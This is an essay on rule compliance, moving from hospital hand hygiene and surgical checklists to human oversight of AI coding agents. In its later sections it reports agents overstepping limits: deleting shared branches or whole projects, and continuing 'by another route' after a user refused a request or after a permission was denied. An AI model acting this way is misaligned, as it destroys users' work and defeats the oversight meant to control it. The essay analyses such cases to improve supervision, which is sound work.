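Monitoring helped more in units where staff already washed their hands relatively often. A hospital that buys monitoring badges because its staff ignore the rule may therefore gain less than the average result suggests. *Obstacles to the successful introduction of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system*, by Levin, Razon and colleagues, describes an intensive care unit where such a system failed and the hospital removed it.

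What managers do with the data probably matters too. At the unit studied in *Internet of things in healthcare for patient safety*, compliance rose until mid-2015, when the nurses stopped receiving daily feedback, and fell in 2016. Some sensors had also broken, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the missing feedback.

Part of the initial gain may come from novelty. *Effect of intermittent deployment of an electronic monitoring system on hand hygiene* describes a rehabilitation unit in Toronto that switched its system on for four weeks at a time, six months apart. *How much does an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system affect compliance*, from Becker's ASC, reports that staff participation rose at the start of each round and then declined. Short rounds of monitoring may keep people interested, but evidence from one unit doesn't show that they work better than continuous monitoring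 with good feedback.

### Signs about patients and signs about staff

A much cheaper remedy is to remind people what the rule is for. Grant and Hofmann thought that warning caregivers about their own health would achieve little, because they could easily remember skipping washing their hands and staying well. The road workers had misjudged vibration by the same reasoning. So the researchers tried drawing attention to the patients instead.

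In the first experiment, researchers put one of three signs, chosen at random, above each of 66 soap and gel dispensers in an American hospital. A cleaning team that did not know the purpose of the study weighed the contents before and after. The table gives the share of each dispenser's contents that people used in two weeks.

| Sign | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Hand hygiene prevents patients from catching diseases" | 37.3% | 54.2% |
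| "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases" | 35.5% | 34.0% |
| "Gel in, wash out" | 38.2% | 40.1% |

Gel use rose by 45% at dispensers with the sign about patients and barely changed at those with other signs. But people may have seen a sign at one dispenser and used another, and patients may have used some of the gel.

Nine months later, Grant and Hofmann repeated the comparison in eight other units of the hospital, where trained observers secretly watched the staff. Compliance rose from 80.7% to 89.2% in the units with the sign about patients, and went from 80.0% to 79.7% in those with the sign about staff.

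This second result is weaker than it looks, because a statistically significant improvement in one group and a non-significant change in the other don't show that the two changes differed. The gap between them is 8.8 points, and a rough calculation from the published counts gives a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because the calculation treats every observation as independent and observations from the same unit tend to be alike. The dispenser experiment is better evidence. Both studies lasted only two weeks after the signs went up, and the researchers warned that the effect might fade.

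A larger study suggests that signs about the benefits to patients may not do much over a longer period. In *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, Vander Weg, Perencevich and colleagues (2019) put up such signs in 58 units of nine American veterans' hospitals. They randomly assigned units to keep the same signs or change them monthly or weekly, to test whether changing the signs would prevent habituation, in which people pay less attention to something they see repeatedly.

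Over about six months, compliance was 50.1% on entering a room, up from 48.9% before, and 65.2% on leaving, up from 63.8%. Neither change was significant. In the units with weekly changes, compliance declined during the trial, though it averaged 49% on entry. The researchers accept that the decline may be due to chance.

This does not quite contradict the earlier experiments. Every unit got signs about patients, so the random assignment tested how often to change the signs, not their message. Many units presumably had reminder signs already. But the new signs did not produce a lasting improvement of 45%.

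Caregivers seem to protect themselves when the danger is obvious. *What are the predictors of hand hygiene compliance* reports 61.7% compliance at moments when washing protects the caregiver and 42.5% when it protects the patient. The veterans' hospitals had a similar gap, with higher compliance on leaving a room than on entering it. Caregivers may wash after touching a patient because their hands feel dirty, and if so, a sign about their own safety adds little. Their hands don't feel dirty on the way in, when the patient is the one at risk.

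Compliance can also fall as fear fades. *Hand hygiene after the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that compliance at one hospital fell from 90.27% to 82.56% as the pandemic receded, and suggests that staff had become less worried. This is some of the better support for the view that people follow a rule while the danger seems real. But the hospital had also taken rigorous measures during the pandemic, so the level of worry may not be the only thing that changed.

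### Several remedies at once

Most hospitals that take hand washing seriously combine several remedies. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends a package that includes alcohol handrub near the patient, training, monitoring with feedback, reminders and support from managers. Recent results vary widely. *Impact of WHO multimodal strategy on hand hygiene in a Tunisian hospital* reports that compliance rose from 19.9% to 23.6%, while *Impact of a multimodal hand hygiene intervention on methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus carriage* reports a rise from 42.7% to 71.3% in Libya. Both studies compared staff before and after the intervention, so other changes at the hospitals may have raised or lowered compliance.

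A 2026 trial in eastern Uganda had a stronger design, with eight health facilities starting the WHO programme at different times in a random order. Tarpley (2026) drew attention to the paper on a health forum, in *World Health Organization Multimodal Improvement Strategy for Hand Hygiene*. According to the paper's key points, compliance rose by more than 50% and remained high during follow-up. The programme included locally made handrub, so staff had both a more convenient way to clean their hands and more reason to do it.

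The largest recent trial measured harm to patients. Lissauer, Gadama and colleagues (2025), in *A multicomponent intervention to improve maternal infection outcomes*, randomly assigned 59 hospitals in Malawi and Uganda to a new programme or to usual care, in which hospitals received the relevant guidelines but no help in applying them. The programme included training, support from hospital leaders, "champions" from existing staff, and regular feedback. Deaths and severe illness from maternal infection affected 1.4% of women in the programme's hospitals and 1.9% in the others, and the benefit lasted throughout the 12 months.

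Hospitals that received only the rules did worse than those that also got people, training and feedback to support them. But hand washing was one of the programme's three goals, alongside preventing infection better and treating sepsis faster. We can't tell how much of the benefit came from cleaner hands, or which part of the programme changed what people did.

Gains in compliance may need renewing. *Effectiveness over time of a multimodal intervention to improve compliance* reports that, in one intensive care unit, compliance with most precautions peaked and then usually began to fall between the fourth and sixth three-month periods. It suggests repeating the intervention within a year.

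A Dutch trial comes closer to isolating the effect of involving staff. Huis, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of a team and leaders-directed strategy to improve nurses' adherence to hand hygiene guidelines*, randomly assigned 67 nursing wards to one of two programmes. Both included education, reminders, feedback and adequate supplies. In one, nurses also set targets as a team, with active support from ward managers and respected colleagues. Compliance in those wards rose from 20% to 53% and was still 53% six months later. In the wards with the standard programme, it rose from 23% to 42% and was 46% six months later.

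The nurses' participation was limited, because they had no say in whether hand washing was necessary. That limit is probably right for a rule with such good evidence. The extra gain could also have come from pressure by colleagues and managers, which might be classed as either acceptance or a penalty.

### The surgical checklist

The surgical checklist shows that the same rule can seem to work very well in one place and hardly at all in another. WHO's version has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre. The team confirms, for example, who the patient is and whether he has had his antibiotics.

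Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries and compared 3,733 patients treated before the change with 3,955 treated afterwards (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

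Ontario's health ministry later made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The 30-day death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in well over 90% of operations.

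In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the checklist had probably failed because teams were not really using it. The Ontario researchers did not watch the operations, so they could not confirm this, but it has happened elsewhere. *Implementing a surgical checklist: More than checking a box* (Levy, Senter and colleagues, 2012) reports on 142 operations on children observed at an American hospital. The hospital's records showed 100% compliance with the 13 checks before the first cut, but the observers saw no team carry out all of them properly, and the average was four.

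The eight hospitals in the 2009 study had more reason to use the checklist properly, because local researchers introduced and explained it to the teams and collected data on the results. Even so, the share of patients who received all six measured safety steps rose only from 34.2% to 56.7%. It would be surprising if this increase alone had almost halved the number of deaths. Some of the fall in deaths may have come from better teamwork, from people working more carefully because researchers were present, or from chance.

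The two studies' findings are also closer than the headlines suggest. A rough calculation from the 2009 figures puts the plausible fall in deaths between 17% and 65%, while the Ontario estimate runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. The ranges overlap narrowly, at a fall of 17% to 20%. Ontario also had less room to improve. In the 2009 study, the death rate at the four hospitals in richer countries fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. The statistically significant fall was at the four in poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%.

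*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial in Norway that supports the checklist itself. Surgical specialties at two hospitals began using it in a random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations, while the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. Ontario's result therefore does little to show that the checklist is useless, but it is good evidence that a requirement to report its use does not guarantee the benefit. Surface compliance probably explains part of the difference, and Ontario's lower starting risk and the uncertainty in the 2009 estimate explain some of the rest.

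### The remedies side by side

Hospital research provides much less evidence about punishment or redesigning the task. None of these hand-washing studies isolates the effect of disciplining an individual. The random inspections of Californian companies remain the better evidence on penalties.

Hospitals could redesign hand washing to take less time. Easy Hands, a trial listed on Syfrah, compares a three-step technique with WHO's six-step one. Hospitals could also drop other precautions that take up the same time. AONL's *Rigorous hand hygiene alone effective in preventing drug-resistant NICU infections* describes a German trial of 9,731 newborns who carried drug-resistant bacteria. Bloodstream infections affected 0.5% of them whether staff relied on hand hygiene alone or also wore gloves and gowns. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from gloves and gowns, perhaps one infection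 prevented for every 400 babies. For now, the best evidence on redesign comes from machinery, such as automatic railway couplers, though operators often bypass safety interlocks.

| Remedy | Best evidence | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Give the reason | Signs about patients raised use of soap and gel by 45% (Grant and Hofmann), but similar signs brought no overall change in 58 units (Vander Weg and colleagues) | Two weeks, when measurement ended; no gain over about six months in the larger study |
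| Involve operators | Wards where nurses also set team targets went from 20% to 53%; wards with the standard programme went from 23% to 46% (Huis and colleagues) | At least six months |
| Monitor | Badges raised dispenser use from 28.4 to 46 a day per bed (Staats and colleagues) | Grew for 20 months, then declined; fell below the starting level after removal |
| Punish | Inspections, with fines for some firms, cut injuries by 9.4% (Levine and colleagues) | Up to five years, at companies |
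| Redesign the task | American deaths from coupling railway cars fell from 1.73 to 0.78 per thousand trainmen as automatic couplers spread (Aldrich) | At least 12 years |

We can't rank the remedies by these numbers, because they measure different things in different places. Compliance was about 80% in one hospital before the new signs and 20% in the Dutch wards, which had far more room to improve. But we can compare how the effects changed over time. Monitoring had a large effect that depended on somebody keeping it up. Better equipment continues to work when managers lose interest, as long as people can't easily get round it. There is good evidence that giving reasons works in the short term, but little sign that the effect lasts.

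### A trial that could decide between them

A fair comparison would test the remedies on similar wards with the same measure. Researchers could randomly assign wards to six groups. Staff in the first group would receive regular reports on their own patients' infections, and staff in the second would set targets and plan their routines as a team. Staff in the third would wear badges and get feedback, while those in the fourth would wear badges and face an agreed penalty for repeated lapses. The fifth group would get a simpler technique and a dispenser beside every bed, and the sixth would carry on as before.

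Counters inside the dispensers would measure hand washing in every ward without identifying anybody. Visible observers would be a poor substitute, since staff might wash more in front of them. After a year, the researchers would hold another lottery to decide which wards in each group lose their remedy, and then keep counting for two more years. The explanations predict different results:

- If safe outcomes mislead people, the infection reports should work, and hand washing should slip gradually after the reports stop.
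- If acceptance matters most, the wards that set their own targets should keep their gains after the meetings end, even at night when few managers are around.
- If people respond mainly to penalties, the badges with penalties should do best, and hand washing should soon return to its old level without them. A fall below that level would support crowding out, because this time chance would have decided which wards lost their badges.
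- If the task is the problem, the wards with the simpler technique should improve even though nobody there has received a new reason or faces a new penalty.

Such a trial would be large but possible. Wards differ for many reasons, so adding more wards helps much more than watching each one for longer. If wards vary as much as Vander Weg and colleagues assumed when planning their study, detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 30 wards in each group, or 180 in total. Detecting a five-point rise would take about four times as many.

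*WHO Global Research Agenda for Hand Hygiene Improvement in Health Care* still lists the roles of monitoring and feedback, and of new electronic systems, as research questions. Researchers would need many more patients to find out whether the extra washing also prevents infections. The trial in Malawi and Uganda that detected a fall from 1.9% to 1.4% included 431,394 women.

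## Whether people who supervise AI agents go the same way

Hospitals needed badges or dispenser counters to learn how often staff washed their hands. The software that runs AI agents can record every approval, so it should be easier to find out whether the people who supervise agents become less careful, as miners and nurses did. Most of the evidence so far dates from 2026 and concerns programmers, who supervise agents in two main ways.

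### Approving actions and reviewing code

When a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, the agent reads and edits files and runs commands on the programmer's computer, usually with the programmer's own permissions. An approval prompt pauses this work and shows the next action for the programmer to allow or refuse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked for approval before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

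Agents sometimes go too far. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on his own machine. An approval prompt gives the user a chance to notice this before the command runs.

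The second task is to review the agent's work once it has finished. The agent submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that somebody reviews before they are added to the project's main code. The reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment, and can also comment on particular lines, run tests or decide the next day. Somebody answering a prompt, by contrast, has to judge a single step while the agent waits, often in the middle of other work.

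In both tasks, the person enforces the same rule every day, that a human should look at a change before it goes ahead. If they click "approve" without reading, the record still shows human approval, which is surface compliance. Approving without reading is a violation only if a written rule told them to read first, and many people who use agents on their own projects have no such rule.

### Four hundred code reviewers

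Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied pull requests that coding agents submitted to public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, over seven months of 2025. They looked at the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these requests, 11,429 reviews in total, and compared each person's early reviews with their late ones.

| | First tenth of a person's reviews | Last tenth |
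|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Between the two extremes, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and line comments fell by 22%. When the researchers split each person's reviews in half instead, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

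To check whether reviewers had become more lenient about all code, Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of pull requests that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025 reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' work and 37.8% of the human work. By June they approved 29.1% of the human work, about ten points less than the agents' work. The agents' requests had not become shorter, so a drop in length does not explain why reviewers approved them more often.

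This comparison is useful but rough, because it uses monthly averages and does not follow the same person across both kinds of code. Human-written requests may also have become harder to approve, if programmers gave the easy jobs to agents and kept the hard ones.

Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation under a growing workload. Their main evidence is that reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before.

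But reviewers comment largely because they have found something to change. If more requests deserve approval, comments will fall even if reviewers read every line. Suppose approvals have no line comments and other reviews average 1.4. The shift towards approval would then reduce the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, which is almost all of the fall. If approvals have half as many comments as other reviews, the shift would explain about two-fifths of the fall. So habituation may explain some of the fall, but we can't tell how much without knowing how many comments approvals usually get.

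The waiting times are ambiguous too. The median wait rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues suggest that requests queued for longer while reviewers spent less time reading them, but they did not measure reading time.

They also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. This would be evidence against the explanation that the agents got better, since a new release reaches everybody at once. But a person's tenth review always comes after his first, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Experience could also raise approval without making reviewers less careful. A reviewer who also sets the agent's tasks may learn which jobs it does well, and then the code he sees will improve even if the agent and his attention stay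 the same.

### Habituation or earned trust

The biggest gap in the study is that Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, as they acknowledge. All four agents they compared received updates during 2025, and if the code got better, people were right to approve more of it.

Invented figures show why the approval rate can't settle this. Suppose a reviewer approves every sound request and every faulty one whose faults he misses.

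| | Requests with a serious fault | Faults the reviewer catches | Requests approved | Requests that are faulty and approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20% | 80% | 84% | 4% |
| Later, if the code improves a lot | 5% | 40% | 98% | 3% |
| Later, if the code improves a little | 15% | 40% | 94% | 9% |

In both of the later cases, the reviewer becomes half as attentive and his approval rate rises. The project ends up slightly safer than before in one case, but takes in more than twice as many faults in the other. The reviewer may not know which case he is in, because a fault he missed looks to him like sound code.

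To answer this question, researchers would need to examine the code that people approved. They could give random samples of early and late approvals to fresh reviewers who don't know the dates, and have them look for serious faults. Detecting a rise from 4% to 9% in the share of approvals with serious faults would take about 380 approvals from each period. Yu and colleagues' data already contain more than 3,500 approvals to sample from. Projects could also record how many approved changes someone later had to undo or repair.

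That would show whether more faults were getting through, but not how closely people were looking. To measure that, researchers could insert known faults into some requests, with the project's consent and before the code reached users, and compare the share that reviewers found early on with the share they found later. Reviewers should relax most with the agents whose code is best if those agents have earned their trust, but about equally with all agents, whatever their record, if the cause is habituation.

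The evidence on this last point is mixed. Among people who reviewed more than one agent's work, approvals rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Codex and Devin (8.7 to 9.8 points), which suggests that the reviewers changed. But that comparison uses only 75 reviewer-agent pairs. Across the larger group of repeat reviewers, approvals rose by 9.1 points for Copilot and only 1.8 for Codex, though the Codex figure is very uncertain.

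### How often people approve, and what they miss

The best figures on approval prompts come from Anthropic, which can see what its users click. Its post about building auto mode said that users accept 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%.

A careful supervisor can still have a high approval rate. If only one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a job, so they do push back sometimes. But people also reject plans for reasons other than danger, such as wanting the work done differently, so we would expect the rejection rates for plans and prompts to differ anyway.

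Anthropic also ran something close to the test with known faults. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding exercise in an environment set up for the study. Partway through, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

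This is better evidence of habituation than Yu and colleagues' data, because the command was dangerous no matter how well the agent had behaved until then. But habituation during the session explains only a small part of the failure, since more than four-fifths of the testers missed the command even when it came early. The testers may have brought the habit from their ordinary work, or they may never have learned to read such commands closely.

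The test may exaggerate the problem. The testers had none of their own files at stake, and they may have assumed that nothing in a paid exercise could do real damage. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized how late in a session each tester saw the command. It also published the results to support a product decision, which was to replace most prompts with an automated check called auto mode. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

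Many people have stopped answering prompts at all. According to the August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands. The German machine operators who disabled their interlocks made a similar choice, although Anthropic's users have an official setting for it.

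Switching off the prompts doesn't always mean a person has stopped supervising. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, says that new users let the agent run without prompts in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and it fits earned trust better than habituation. However, this kind of supervision works only while the person is watching, and interrupting the agent doesn't bring back a file it has already deleted.

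### Why people stop reading prompts

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people what they were thinking when they clicked, which logs don't record. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may well be higher, since people don't always notice this in themselves.

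Familiarity was the main reason. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but kept seeing similar requests, and "after that, I stopped caring". The road workers said something very similar about their twenty years of drilling. The number of requests was another reason, and one person said there was no way to go through them all.

Time pressure also mattered. An interviewee with a delivery due in three hours described generating, testing and shipping code without reading anything. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Reading every prompt properly would be like working to rule on the railways, and could take up much of the time that the agent was supposed to save the programmer.

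People stay more careful about some requests than others. In the survey, 76.6% said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. One interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, so other people's accidents can have some effect. This selective attention is sensible, but users have to read at least part of a prompt to notice that it is unusual, and those who approve by default don't read it.

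These answers are self-reports from volunteers, many of whom the researchers found through professional contacts and social media. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. Anthropic's testers were different people doing a different job, but their results are a reason to doubt that figure.

Some developers want software to learn from a user's past approvals and make similar decisions for him. Salerno and colleagues conclude that if he approved an action because he was tired or in a hurry, the software would turn that lapse into a standing permission. Each of NASA's approvals of the damaged seals supported the next in much the same way.

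### Rules that users write for themselves

If people ignore prompts because somebody else designed them, they might do better with rules of their own, as Gouldner's idea of representative rules suggests. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in an imaginary day of emails, travel and shopping. Eleven of the actions were needed for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the task required.

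One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the user. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for each action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
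| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, the group with its own rules blocked a smaller share of overreach than the other two groups: 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review. The second difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

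The rules had little effect because most of them only made the assistant ask for permission, and participants usually gave it. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, the user had approved 133, and an "allow" rule had permitted the other 15. Nearly half the group (17 of 35) approved at least one action that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take.

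Oddly, people who set their own rules approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw, while those who had to approve every action let through only 40%. Selection explains part of the difference, because anyone who chose "never" for private information did not see those prompts. But it doesn't explain all of it, since in the whole group that set rules, 19 of 35 people let the assistant read their private messages, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that approved each action. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. Yan's experiment can't confirm this, though participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

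The exercise took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages, so we can learn little from it about fatigue or what people would do with their own bank accounts. Yan also added people to the rules group later without random assignment, although the result was similar among the randomly assigned participants. Overreach was not always harmful. In the group that approved each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome.

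Even so, the experiment is a useful warning about treating acceptance of the rules as a remedy. The participants had written the rules themselves and presumably had no objection to them, but a rule that requires the user's approval works only if the user refuses the right actions. The model's review also referred all seven overreach actions to the user, who approved 46% of them. Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten did not make people better at refusing these actions.

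### When agents damage files

These studies measure approval and attention, but not damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. "YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent do everything without asking. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, such as deleted documents or a wiped drive. The rest described either demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet caused known harm.

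The user's review played a part in 105 reports. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve its actions automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action (some reports involved both). A prompt usually shows the command but not which files it will change. Zhong and colleagues also mention that a session can produce hundreds of prompts, which is why some people accept the risk of turning them off.

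One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up some duplicate files. Later, with the protection still off, the agent deleted 90% of the project. The German operators' devices had also often stayed disabled after the original task was finished.

The 80 reports of automatic approval make up 28% of the total, but this doesn't show how dangerous automatic approval is, because people publish what goes wrong and nobody counted the sessions that ended well. If a quarter of all sessions run without prompts, as in Claude Code, then 28% is close to what we would expect if prompts made no difference. We can't conclude that prompts make no difference, though, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and the people who turn prompts off may do different kinds of work.

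The user was seldom the only cause, so an investigator who blamed only the person who switched off the prompts would miss much of what went wrong. Model errors contributed to the incidents in 168 reports, and failures in the protections around the model contributed to those in 218. The harm was often serious. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved losses that nobody could fully recover.

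### How far the workplace comparison goes

Much of the evidence from industry also applies to people who supervise AI agents, because checking takes time and skipping a check usually does no visible harm. But three differences affect how quickly supervisors start skipping checks and what anyone can learn from it.

The first is how often the prompts come. Anthropic speaks of dozens or hundreds of decisions a day and reports, from an analysis of some 400,000 sessions, that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Somebody who answers 100 prompts each working day reaches 5,000 in ten weeks, and can by then be as confident as the worker in the earlier example was after twenty years. Anthropic's testers grew less watchful within a single session.

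The supervisor may have even less reason for confidence than the worker. Their records can't rule out a risk of 6 in 10,000, which would give the worker an accident about every seven years. At the same risk, a supervisor who approves 100 actions a day would let through 15 dangerous ones a year. Some of his 5,000 approvals may also have caused harm that he didn't notice. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of harm, and where it was known whether users had noticed it, they noticed only later in 10% of the reports and never in 8%.

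The second difference is that the agent keeps changing. An electrician can reasonably assume that next month's lift will behave like this month's, but a new release can change what an agent does overnight. Even published tests go out of date quickly. In its August announcement, Anthropic compared its automated check with a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex, using the versions available on 17 July, and added in a footnote that OpenAI had since released a new version that could change the results.

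Updates complicate the idea of earned trust, because the version that earned it may no longer be in use. The old version's record still has some value, since a newer agent will often be more reliable. But users may also give a more capable agent bigger jobs, where a mistake does more harm. Users can also trust an agent too little, if they keep checking every line because of faults that an update has since removed.

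Unlike lifts and gas-filled pits, agents also respond to a refusal. After one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether this route respected the limits they had tried to set. Agents are often meant to look for alternatives, and the alternative may be safe. But a person who refuses an agent's request can be less sure that the refusal settles the matter than a foreman who locks a gate.

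The third difference helps supervisors: software can log every decision. A foreman's off-the-record chat leaves no record, but a company that uses agents can keep each prompt, the answer, how long it took and the change that followed. It could track its reviewers from their first approval, even if nothing goes wrong. Many users would welcome some of this, since 57.9% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents wanted lasting records of what their agents had done.

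A log records that somebody approved an action, but not how carefully they reviewed it. If they approve a forty-line script after one second, we know they didn't read it. If they take a minute, they may have studied every line, or they may have been away from their desk.

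## What organisations should ask of the people who oversee AI tools

A log can't show how carefully somebody read a request, so an organisation has to decide how far to rely on its reviewers. Some people want a person to approve every consequential action before an agent takes it. Others think that anyone who approves requests all day will soon stop reading them, so they would rather have fixed technical limits and a named person who is accountable for what the agent does.

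### The case for a person's approval

An agent can delete a database in seconds, and often only the person who set the task knows what they meant by it. Approval gives that person a last chance to stop an irreversible mistake. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, also gives a moral argument in IBM's *The ethicist's rule*, where she says that the human being is "the only accountable entity". She therefore opens every reference an AI system gives her to check that it exists and supports the claim.

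European law partly supports this view. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This duty was postponed, and now applies to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028.

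*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". For some systems that identify people, the article also forbids anyone to act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police and border authorities can be exempt where this would be disproportionate under the law.

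None of this requires a person to approve each action. A company could arguably comply by letting a system run while someone watches who can stop it. Most coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk categories anyway. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, since the road workers were aware of white finger. The two-person rule is stronger in principle, but it adds little if the second reviewer just trusts the first.

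The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* defends human control but doubts that it stays effective without upkeep. It cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots had error rates of about 55% in some scenarios, although they had the information they needed to catch the fault. It calls for rules that require reviewers to demonstrate that they can override the system, because their presence is little evidence that they can.

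### The case for fixed limits

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told the technology news site The Register that human approval was not necessarily the gold standard. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* quotes him as saying that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

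Brandwine calls this the normalization of deviance and compares it to a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day but ignores many of them after weeks of false ones. His example is closer to habituation, because the nurse has stopped noticing the alarms while the definition of an emergency has stayed the same. But Anthropic's testers showed a similar decline and were less likely to refuse a dangerous command late in a session.

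Amazon places three layers of limits on what its agents can do. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, such as deleting whole servers. Each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and a policy generated for each task narrows those permissions to what the user seems to want. Each agent also has its own identity, so the log distinguishes what an agent did on a user's behalf from what the user did.

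Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA* notes that since March 2026 the company's platform for running agents has included a feature that checks each action against rules kept outside the agent's code. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* adds that Amazon sells an AI recruiter that interviews people with no human in the loop. *Get the foundation right* (Moore, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that AI safety could not rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold in deploying AI. Brandwine may still be right, but his published remarks would be more convincing if they included figures on how Amazon's own reviewers had performed.

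He doesn't claim that the limits are foolproof. An agent told to upgrade a database may settle on deleting and recreating it, and if it learns only that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to do the same thing. He says that results improved dramatically when Amazon told agents why an action was forbidden. That may help, but an explanation is only another instruction, which the agent might not follow, so the ban also has to cover other ways of doing the same thing.

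Fixed limits work well for actions that are always wrong. They are much less useful when the same action can be right one day and wrong the next, like the command to delete old branches. Someone who knows the task's purpose has to decide those cases, and can do it properly only if there are few. Suppose a team's agents take 1,000 actions a day and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking every action would take about 83 hours. If fixed rules settle 990 of them, one person can check the other ten in 50 minutes.

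Fewer requests won't be enough by themselves, as Yan's experiment showed. Reviewers also need the time and knowledge to judge what they see.

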